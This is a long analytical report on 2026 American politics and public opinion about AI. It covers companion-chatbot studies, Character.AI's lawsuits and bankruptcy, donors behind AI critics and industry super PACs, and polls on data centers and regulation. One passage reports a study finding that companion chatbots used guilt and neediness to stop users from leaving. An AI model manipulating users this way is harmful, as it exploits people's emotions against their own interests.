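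Guingrich and Graziano (2025) used a better comparison in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups' social lives did not differ significantly afterward. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small effect, and using an app for ten minutes a day is very different from the attachment that Grayston heard about.

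Other experiments have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp, Uğuralp and colleagues reported that a short conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching YouTube. Participants felt this relief repeatedly over a week of daily sessions. That helps people who have nobody to call, but a week is too short to show whether they stop looking for human friends.

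For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), Zhang, Zhao, Hancock and colleagues surveyed 1,131 people who had chosen their own companions on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. They also read chats donated by 244 of them. People who used the service for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively and had little support from other people. The survey cannot determine whether the lower well-being came before or after the use for companionship.

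Brief use therefore seems harmless or mildly comforting for most adults. Grayston could be right about heavy use, but the evidence is mostly correlational, and none of these four studies measured effects on marriage. They also provide little evidence about children, who use companions widely. In a survey of 1,060 American teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that 72% had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly.

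### The social media verdicts

Mickle presents social media as one reason the public distrusts AI, and cites the two March 2026 verdicts. According to the Miami Herald copy, the Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube, while Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, together make more than $50 billion in profit each quarter, or $6 million about every 16 minutes. However, the award was for a single young user, and many other families have filed similar suits.

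Federal law protects platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. The plaintiff's lawyers in Los Angeles therefore argued that design features such as endless scrolling had caused the harm. Lawyers for families harmed by chatbots also argue that the product is defective, so the verdict may encourage them.

The verdicts came too late to explain how these critics got started. The Boise group was already meeting three months earlier. Grayston's piece appeared the week after the verdicts, but it does not mention them and draws instead on his own experience of Facebook. The verdicts may have made other people more receptive to what he and the Gardners were already telling them.

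### Character.AI and the money

Unlike the shared grievance, the harms that worry Grayston have little to do with class. A wealthy family's child can become attached to a chatbot as easily as a farmer's. PauseAI's fear of extinction is even further from the grievance, since extinction would kill everyone, including billionaires.

AI companies have "powerful financial incentives" to make chatbots more appealing, according to *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025), a commentary from the research institute RAND. De Freitas and two colleagues found more direct evidence in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, and in more than a third of them the chatbot used guilt, neediness or another tactic to keep the user from leaving. In experiments, such replies made people stay and send more messages, often out of curiosity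 or anger.

The best-known case of alleged harm involves Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense and sexualized attachment. Other families brought similar suits. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, and in November the company stopped open-ended chats for minors. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused her son's death.

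Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, Futurism). In early December a buyer bid a little over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. State attorneys general objected to transferring users' chats with their companions (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, TechSpot, November 2026). The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) confirms that the buyer will receive user data, except the accounts and data of under-18s.

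Character.AI can still be an example of AI profits going to the wealthy, even though it went bankrupt. Its founders had left two years earlier. In *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius Who Quit in Frustration* (2024), the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal with Google bought out the company's investors and earned one founder, Noam Shazeer, hundreds of millions of dollars.

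## Who funds the critics and who funds their opponents

The Gardners joined PauseAI US, and Grayston turned to the Alliance for Secure AI Action. Both organizations already had donors with ties to effective altruism. The Miami Herald copy of the Times report names Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, as funders of some of the groups that newcomers find. Mickle writes that the industry has put hundreds of millions of dollars into super PACs to target politicians who question AI. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

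### What the records disclose

Super PACs active in federal elections must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and report what they spend for or against each candidate. Nonprofits file an annual Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service, often many months after the year ends. The form lists the nonprofit's revenue, spending and the grants it made, but the public copy usually omits its donors' names. A researcher can then trace a gift only if it came from a foundation or charity that lists it in its own filing. A rich person who gives directly to an advocacy group may leave no public record.

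Many groups on both sides are advocacy nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such a group doesn't have to disclose even how much it has raised until its annual filing, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* To influence a federal election, it must either report its advertisements to the FEC or give to a PAC that reports the gift. The PAC's report names only the nonprofit, so the nonprofit's donors stay anonymous.

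FEC reports also don't always show where money goes. Leading the Future, the largest industry network, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog group alleges that this violates disclosure rules.

### The critics' national groups

A profile of PauseAI US compiled from tax filings lists one grant, $100,000 from Manifold for Charity in 2024, for work through mid-2025. Manifold for Charity runs a website where donors, many of them effective altruists, choose projects to support, so the money may have come from several people. The grant would pay for about one employee. PauseAI US has probably received other gifts from individuals, which would not appear in such a profile.

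Funding for the Alliance for Secure AI Action is harder to trace. Mickle does not name the group's donors or say how much they gave. Its leader, Brendan Steinhauser, is a former organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009.

Steinhauser also helped staff Humans First, whose origins are much better documented. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, incorporated the group in California in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It began as nonpartisan, with a left and a right wing. To lead the right wing, Steinhauser recommended Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. In April the group became purely conservative, with Kremer as chair.

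The Center for AI Safety gave Humans First a startup loan. Kremer told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid it, but declined to disclose the amount. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Moskovitz backs.

Moskovitz is linked to Humans First through the center. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, puts the center's revenue for 2022 through 2024 at about $33 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $10.6 million of that and Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave $1.9 million, together 38% of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave another $3.8 million in 2024 and 2025.

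Kremer rejected the connection in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She said Moskovitz had not given to the center for several years and Humans First had taken no money from him. Her first statement overstates the gap, since the Good Ventures grant dates from 2024, at most two and a half years before she spoke. Her second may be literally true, but Humans First started with a loan from an organization that Moskovitz had helped fund.

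Omidyar's role is less clear. Mickle does not say which groups he funds, and neither Transformer nor the Washington Examiner mentions him in its account of Humans First.

The Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and other conservative organizations launched the Alliance for a Better Future on March 23, 2026, with plans to spend at least eight figures that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The launch announcement named members but no donors. Congress.wiki's *Alliance for a Better Future* lists one lobbying filing, with no amount.

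The alliance's election spending is easier to find. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records just over $1 million for the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, $810,000 in Maine and $171,000 in Iowa. In Kansas the alliance bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". All four candidates lost. Mickle describes a movement that ranges from Bannon to Sanders, but at least one group that wants AI rules campaigned against having Sanders write them.

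Effective altruist donors also turn down people who share their worries. The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran it, appealed publicly for money because traditional donors had declined to keep it going, and he warned that it would close within 30 days.

### Public First and Anthropic

Most of the election money supporting AI regulation comes through Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs. By the end of June it said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its best-known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections.

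Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs by the spring. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that, given this condition, the money must have come from other donors, who remain anonymous. A few people gave to the super PACs directly and so had to be named, among them the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

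Anthropic would be an awkward ally for the critics Mickle describes, who believe that AI companies care mainly about profit. It is one of the largest AI companies, and it is helping to pay for the campaign to regulate the industry. Anthropic may sincerely want regulation, but it may also expect to cope with strict rules better than its rivals.

### Leading the Future and Meta

Leading the Future began in August 2025 and wants light federal rules that override state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* traces nearly all of the group's money to four people. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and that the company is staying out of the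 midterms.

The network passes money to Think Big, which supports some Democrats and opposes others, and to American Mission, which works in Republican races. Together the committees raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million across 50 races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had just over $20 million left after the election. The other $23 million or so presumably went to staff, state races and an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI.

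Build American AI does not have to name its donors. It had about $50 million in August 2026, when it announced advertising in favor of data centers in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, far more than its super PACs have reported to the FEC. Build American AI's money helps explain the difference.

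Meta built a separate operation for elections in the states, where legislators were writing most of the country's AI laws. By early 2026 it had committed about $65 million to committees including the American Technology Excellence Project and one in California. State committees generally report to state agencies or the Internal Revenue Service, so tallies based on FEC reports miss them.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

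Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first major state laws on AI safety. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan's 12th district, Think Big attacked him over a former job at the data company Palantir. In an interview with Bores excerpted in New Savanna's *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026), Ezra Klein pointed out that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was helping to fund the attacks.

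Both sides spent much of their money in the last weeks of the race. By May 29, less than four weeks before the Democratic primary, Think Big had spent $3.98 million against Bores and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $2.98 million for him, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Think Big's final total was $8.2 million. Stan puts Public First's total at about $15 million, but The Intercept's figure of $21.3 million for both networks implies about $13 million for Public First. Fortune (2026) gives $27 million for all the rival AI factions, a figure that probably includes smaller groups that also backed Bores.

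By any of these figures, Bores's supporters outspent the industry network by more than three to two, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The result is weak evidence of whether the attacks worked. Bores might have lost to Lasher even without the attacks, or he might have done worse without Public First's help. Leading the Future did not celebrate in public. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue, which was not the network's goal.

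### The record in November

Both networks had strong records in the primaries, but a committee can get such a record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. CNBC counted 25 winners among Leading the Future's 28 candidates, with two races still to come, and only one of Public First's 11 candidates, Bores, had lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modeled. Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

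The AI networks mostly avoided close races in the fall. As of late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in one of these elections supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Tallies of the amount range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

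The groups that favor regulation had mixed results. In Colorado's 8th district, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost. In Alabama's 2nd, it spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win the Republican primary, but he lost in November. In North Carolina's 1st, Leading the Future supported Laurie Buckhout in her primary. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, later spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

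Stan cites a Fortune tally in which most Republicans backed by either side lost in the closest races. Democrats did well nationally, so these losses are weak evidence of a backlash against AI money. They do show that the money could not protect most of these candidates in a bad year for their party. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Comparing the sums

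| Group | Money on record | Known donors |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | $100,000 grant in 2024 | Manifold for Charity |
| Humans First | Loan of unknown size | Center for AI Safety |
| Alliance for a Better Future | About $2 million on Senate races | None named at launch |
| Public First Action and its super PACs | $80 million, by its own account | Anthropic, Dario Amodei, others |
| Leading the Future and affiliates | More than $140 million, by its own account | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans |
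| Meta's state committees | About $65 million | Meta |

Leading the Future and Meta together had about $205 million, more than twice as much as Public First. The Times report's "hundreds of millions" is therefore a fair description of the money raised or committed, but much of it had not been spent on elections. Saying that the money targeted politicians who question AI is less accurate. Leading the Future's super PACs spent 78% of their $37.6 million supporting candidates, and the $8.2 million they spent opposing candidates all went against Bores.

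The two sides spent nearly equal amounts in congressional races. According to Stan, all AI super PACs together spent $79 million, so groups outside Leading the Future's network must have spent about $41 million, and most of those groups wanted stronger rules. Little of this money reached people like the Gardners. Public First's spending on Bores alone was at least 130 times the only recorded grant to PauseAI US.

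These totals leave out the much larger sums that donors have given to AI safety research. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, claims that effective altruists spent $5.9 billion in six years, but that total covers left-of-center political causes and general grantmaking, so it does not measure spending against AI companies. But some safety donors have moved toward persuading the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, paid a popular creator to make a video that drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own YouTube channel drew about 8,000 in 2025 and 2026.

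### The astroturf charge

An astroturf campaign looks like a spontaneous local movement but is organized and paid for by others. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was making a version of the astroturfing charge by November 2025, when he blamed a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public hostility to AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

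The most detailed case concerns Humans First. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel noted that the group's founders did not advertise their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, that the center had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's grantmaker, and that the group's Instagram account showed almost only staff of allied organizations. Sacks's March 2026 post sharing the essay drew over 21 million views, and Elon Musk called it "troubling", according to NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Schachtel has an interest too, as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that promotes the Trump administration's approach to AI.

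Schachtel's facts about the founding and the money are largely accurate. The grant records add up to $12.5 million, close to his figure. His conclusion that the aim is censorship is less convincing, since he cites no proposal from Humans First to control what chatbots may say about politics. Joe Allen, the conservative writer who Schachtel says was recruited by the founders for cover, replied that he had been working on the subject for many years.

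Opponents of data centers face a different accusation, that their money comes from abroad. WXPR (2026) reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May, "It's not organic and local, some of this is foreign-sourced dark money." Several think tanks allied with the industry or the administration made the same claim in reports. They offered little direct evidence and pointed to overseas grants to US environmental groups, which typically spend only a small fraction of their resources on data centers, according to Raw Story's *'Gaslighting 101'*.

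One target was Alliance for a Better Utah, which is suing over a data center on behalf of five residents. For *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, which was normal for the past decade. That makes a large foreign subsidy during those years unlikely, though the 2024 filing would not show a later gift.

Even some accusers accept that the local opponents are genuine. Power the Future, a pro-energy nonprofit, claims that national groups supply the talking points and the lawyers, but also writes, "The residents at those town halls are real." The Daily Wire accuses Democratic operatives of steering a Facebook group with more than 170,000 members, but makes a similar concession about the group. The remaining charge, that outsiders influence people who were already angry, is plausible, and it is true of most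 political movements.

The industry has used the same methods. In fiscal 2024, a group called Virginia Connects spent about $700,000 on mailers and text messages promoting data centers to the state's residents, according to Tech Policy Press.

### Founders, funders and protesters

The dispute is confusing partly because people conflate a group's founders, its funders and the crowd at its events. Employees of an AI safety nonprofit founded Humans First, for example, and that nonprofit lent it money. But most people at one of its protests in the summer of 2026, against a data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, were there for another reason.

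Transformer's reporter found more than 30 protesters there, including Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. Most of those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned only that day that Kremer had worked on the January 6 rally. Because local groups had signed themselves up for a national day of protest, Humans First gained protesters it had not brought together itself.

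Many of the local fights are also older than the group. Fortune (2026) reported that residents of Matthews, North Carolina, packed meetings about a proposed data center in the fall of 2025, and that the developers withdrew the proposal from an October agenda after the mayor told them the vote against it would be unanimous. Humans First did not exist until January 2026, so it could not have started the opposition there. This argument is weaker for PauseAI Boise, which the Gardners set up as a chapter of an organization that already existed and had its own demands.

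Donors usually look for people who already agree with them, so outside money would not prove that the Gardners were voicing someone else's opinions. Money can still determine which opinions the public hears, as ControlAI's paid video shows, and which demands a group puts first. A musician angry about copyright may collect signatures for an international treaty partly because the organization ready to help him wanted one. By contrast, Mickle reports that Bart Snyder funded the Wolcott campaign against the three officials himself, and mentions no national group or outside donor.

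## What polls and survey experiments show

For public opinion, the Times report relies on a Quinnipiac University poll. Mickle writes that 55% of adults in the poll saw AI as a force for harm rather than good, but Quinnipiac's interviewers asked a narrower question, whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in the respondent's day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another 34% expected more good, and 11% gave no opinion. Answers varied a lot by subject, with 64% expecting more harm in education but an almost even split on health care, 45% to 43%.

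### How precise the 55% is

Quinnipiac phoned 1,397 randomly selected adults from March 19 to 23, 2026. The margin of error estimates how far a random sample's result is likely to be from the whole population's. For a share p in a sample of n people, it is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n), where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a share of 55% in Quinnipiac's sample, this is 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 1,397) = 0.026, or about 2.6 percentage points.

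Quinnipiac reports a larger margin of error, 3.3 points, because it includes the design effect. This is the precision a poll loses, mainly because the pollster counts some respondents more heavily to make the sample match the population. The poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 880 people. If the people who refused to take part resemble those who answered, the true figure is probably between 52% and 58%.

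Women (61%) were more likely than men (49%) to expect harm. The gap between Democrats (59%) and Republicans (52%) was smaller, which fits Mickle's description of a movement that crosses party lines.

The 55% expecting more harm was up 11 points from April 2025, when Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found 44% expecting more harm, 38% more good and 18% with no opinion. The share expecting more good fell by only four points over the year, so much of the rise may have come from people who previously had no opinion.

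### Why polls disagree

Other pollsters in 2026 found that between 31% and 57% of respondents took a negative view. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters whether AI's benefits outweigh its costs (The Washington Times, 2026). Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact on society and on themselves over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) cover similar questions.

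| Source | Subject | Negative | Positive | Equal or both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Own day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |
| The Washington Times (NBC News) | Costs and benefits | 57% | 34% | None reported |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Society | 40% | 16% | 31% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Oneself | 31% | 23% | 27% |
| Gallup | Harm and good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
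| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The United States | 39% | 18% | 35% |

Most of the disagreement is between polls that offered a middle answer and polls that did not. In polls without a middle answer, a majority is negative. When there is one, many people choose it, and about 40% are negative about AI's effect on the country. The middle answer seems to attract optimists especially. Among people who picked a side, 81% were negative in Gallup's poll, which offered a middle answer, compared with 62% in Quinnipiac's, which did not.

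People also expect AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Quinnipiac's polling on work, 70% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of employed people were concerned about their own. Some people may be too optimistic about their own prospects, while others may be right that the losses will fall on someone else.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults its best-known question, how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. These answers don't show that people expect harm, since a patient can be more concerned than excited about an operation and still expect it to help. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% of adults were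 both.

The trends in the Pew and Gallup polls are less dramatic than Quinnipiac's 11-point rise. In Pew Research Center's series, concern jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. In Gallup's, the share who see more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%. Americans became more negative in the year before the Times report, but by these two measures they had been about as wary in 2023.

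### Who Americans expect to gain

In May 2026, YouGov (2026) asked how likely AI is to create economic gains that benefit everyone, and 64% of respondents thought it unlikely. Democrats were the most doubtful, with 48% answering "very unlikely" compared with 31% of Republicans. Adults under 30 were the most hopeful age group, but only 45% of them thought it likely.

The question is an imperfect test of the shared grievance, because a person who expects programmers to gain and truck drivers to lose would also answer "unlikely". Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) is a better test. In this Ipsos survey, 51% of workers thought the benefits of AI at work would go only or mostly to business owners and executives, 6% thought they would go mostly to workers, and about 14% expected nobody to benefit. Groundwork campaigns on economic inequality, but the sample was sound, with 1,533 people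 aged 18 to 75 from a randomly recruited panel, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). However, "business owners" could include local shopkeepers as well as Silicon Valley billionaires.

People are less likely to raise the complaint unprompted. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that about one in five people who answered an open question mentioned job losses, automation or the concentration of wealth. Many more support sharing the money when a pollster suggests it. JUST Capital found that 65% of Americans, including 62% of Republicans, think everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Support was similar across income levels.

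If the shared grievance were mainly a working-class opinion, richer people should hold it less often. Quinnipiac's results by household income allow a rough test:

| Household income | More harm than good in daily life | AI's leaders do not represent my interests | Oppose an AI data center in my community | Use AI at work (employed people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 60% | 45% | 66% | 11% |
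| $50,000–100,000 | 55% | 53% | 68% | 27% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 55% | 52% | 69% | 41% |
| Over $200,000 | 41% | 48% | 56% | 62% |

The richest households are clearly less worried about AI's effect on their own lives. They may be only about a tenth of the sample, which would put their margin of error near 10 points, but Quinnipiac found a wider gap in 2025. They also use AI at work far more often than others, so they may see more of its benefits.

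Income makes little difference to whether people feel that AI's developers represent them. The poorest group was slightly less likely than the richest to say they felt unrepresented, and more likely to say they did not know enough to answer. Party matters more. Among Democrats, 54% felt unrepresented, compared with 35% of Republicans. Distrust of the people who run AI is therefore common among working-class Americans, but no more common than among much wealthier ones.

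Class does not consistently predict worry about jobs either. In YouGov's May poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs their families rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 60% of blue-collar workers were not concerned at all about their own jobs, compared with 41% of white-collar workers. In a survey of 51,993 Americans that Anthropic conducted in late 2025, 64% worried about AI costing jobs, and the worry rose with education, The Decoder reported.

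More educated Americans also tend to be more concerned about AI's environmental impact. In an AP-NORC poll from September 2025, 41% of Americans were at least very concerned about it. The share was 45% among college graduates and 25% among people who had not finished high school, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*.

### A data center nearby

Americans' opinions of local data centers have changed much faster than their opinions of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about both in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same. Most respondents took part both times, and among those 1,241 people opposition rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so a different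 mix of respondents cannot explain the change (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Heatmap Pro, which covers the energy industry, found an even steeper rise among registered voters. In polls that used the same wording each time, opposition rose from 42% in August 2025 to 51% in February 2026 and about 75% in August 2026, as reported in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

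Opposition to data centers depends on how pollsters ask the question. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found 65% opposed and Gallup 71%, while Annenberg found only 49% at about the same time. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed construction, and 30% did. Quinnipiac and Gallup also specified that the data center was for AI, which may have increased opposition. America Is All In (2026), a climate coalition, found that respondents favored data centers in general by nine points but opposed them in their own community by nine points.

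Some of the more favorable results come from interested parties or from earlier dates. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions that calls research on the subject limited, cites a 2025 survey by Airedale by Modine, which makes cooling equipment for data centers. In that survey, 45% expected a positive effect on their community and 19% a negative one. A November 2025 YouGov poll reported in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) also found more support (40%) than opposition (32%). Many people had probably not thought much about the subject yet.

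When Gallup asked about a nuclear power plant in nearly identical wording, 53% were opposed, 18 points fewer than opposed a data center. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, the differences by income were too small to be meaningful. Opposition was 71% in households with incomes under $50,000 and 67% in those with $100,000 or more, according to the detailed tables from Gallup (2026). Opposition also varied little with AI use. Annenberg found that 60% of heavy users were opposed, compared with 64% of people who had not used AI in the past month.

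The reasons people object are harder to establish, because their answers depend on how the question is asked. Quinnipiac read opponents a list of three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. When Gallup let opponents answer in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, but only about a fifth mentioned economic harms of any kind, including higher utility bills. Worry about bills is real, but offering it as a listed reason makes it look more dominant. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, found that support depended most on whether people thought a data center would make their community a better place to live.

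Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in various areas* (2026) found that in January 2026, more Americans thought data centers were mostly good for local jobs (25%) than mostly bad (15%). But supporters are much less likely to act. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 40% of adults said they would consider signing a petition against a local data center, while fewer than 10% would consider acting in favor of one. A county board could therefore hear mostly from opponents even where opinion is fairly divided.

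### Regulation and voters' priorities

Most Americans agree with the critics that government should do more to regulate AI. Quinnipiac found that 74% think it is not doing enough, including 59% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little and 8% said too much. Yet many people who want more regulation doubt that the government can do it well. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% have little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively.

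Majority support for regulation leaves open which rules people want and which level of government should make them. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third were unsure. That gives the White House some support for a national approach, but Annenberg did not ask whether federal law should override existing state laws.

AI also ranked low among voters' concerns, at least early in the year. In a December 2025 AP-NORC poll, only 3% named anything related to technology, AI or social media when asked for five problems the government should prioritize, according to *What the public really thinks about AI*. A Navigator survey found that 7% of voters considered AI a top-five issue. In February 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues, according to the advocacy group Climate Power (2026), though it was gaining importance faster than any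 other. These rankings predate the summer's rise in opposition to data centers, so they may understate how much AI mattered to voters by November.

### Why people use what they distrust

About half of American adults (49%) now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Gottfried and colleagues, and a quarter use them daily. Quinnipiac found that 51% had used AI to research something, but only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. People can use a chatbot to find a recipe or draft a letter without fully trusting it if they check the result. They can also use it while believing the technology will eliminate jobs, since refusing to use it would not save any of those jobs.

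The benefits people report are also mostly personal. In the Pew survey, 30% of adults said chatbots help their productivity and only 5% said they hurt it. Many of the harms they expect, such as lost jobs, would fall mainly on other people, though 71% thought AI would make their own personal information less secure.

Regular users are less pessimistic. Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of nonusers, and the gap remained after researchers accounted for party, age, income and other characteristics. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like AI may use it more. But in Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

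*The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compared August polls of Anthropic's employees and the US public. Among the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do. Enthusiastic employees may have been more likely to respond, which would exaggerate the gap. If the answers are representative, the public differs from Anthropic's staff more about how fast AI will improve than about what it can do now. Better-informed people would not necessarily be happier about AI, since someone who expects Nobel-level discoveries may also expect more job losses.

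### Experiments on arguments about AI

Polls cannot show whether the critics' arguments change minds. Survey experiments can, because researchers randomly assign people to read different arguments, so any later difference in opinion that is too large for chance must come from what they read. Few experiments have tested arguments like the critics'. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* compares kinds of local investment that companies might offer to win support for data centers, and Caltech gave some respondents comparisons that put a data center's water and electricity use in context.

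Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. About 3,300 read no argument, and three groups of roughly 2,700 each read a different statement by a fictional politician. In the pessimistic statement, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs. The third statement gave both sides. Respondents had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

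The table gives the effects in percentage points, compared with people who read nothing:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

Without any statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic argument, which was three paragraphs long, raised support to about 71%, but it had little effect on which remedies people favored. Support for redistribution rose slightly after all three statements, including the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), in which workers watched videos of AI performing their own most frequent task. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.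 Fear of AI may therefore do more to help critics who want regulation than those who want to share out the profits.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicizing AI makes people less willing to mobilize, but their results are more limited. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign a petition, while the pessimistic statement, which most resembles the critics' message, had no significant effect in either direction.

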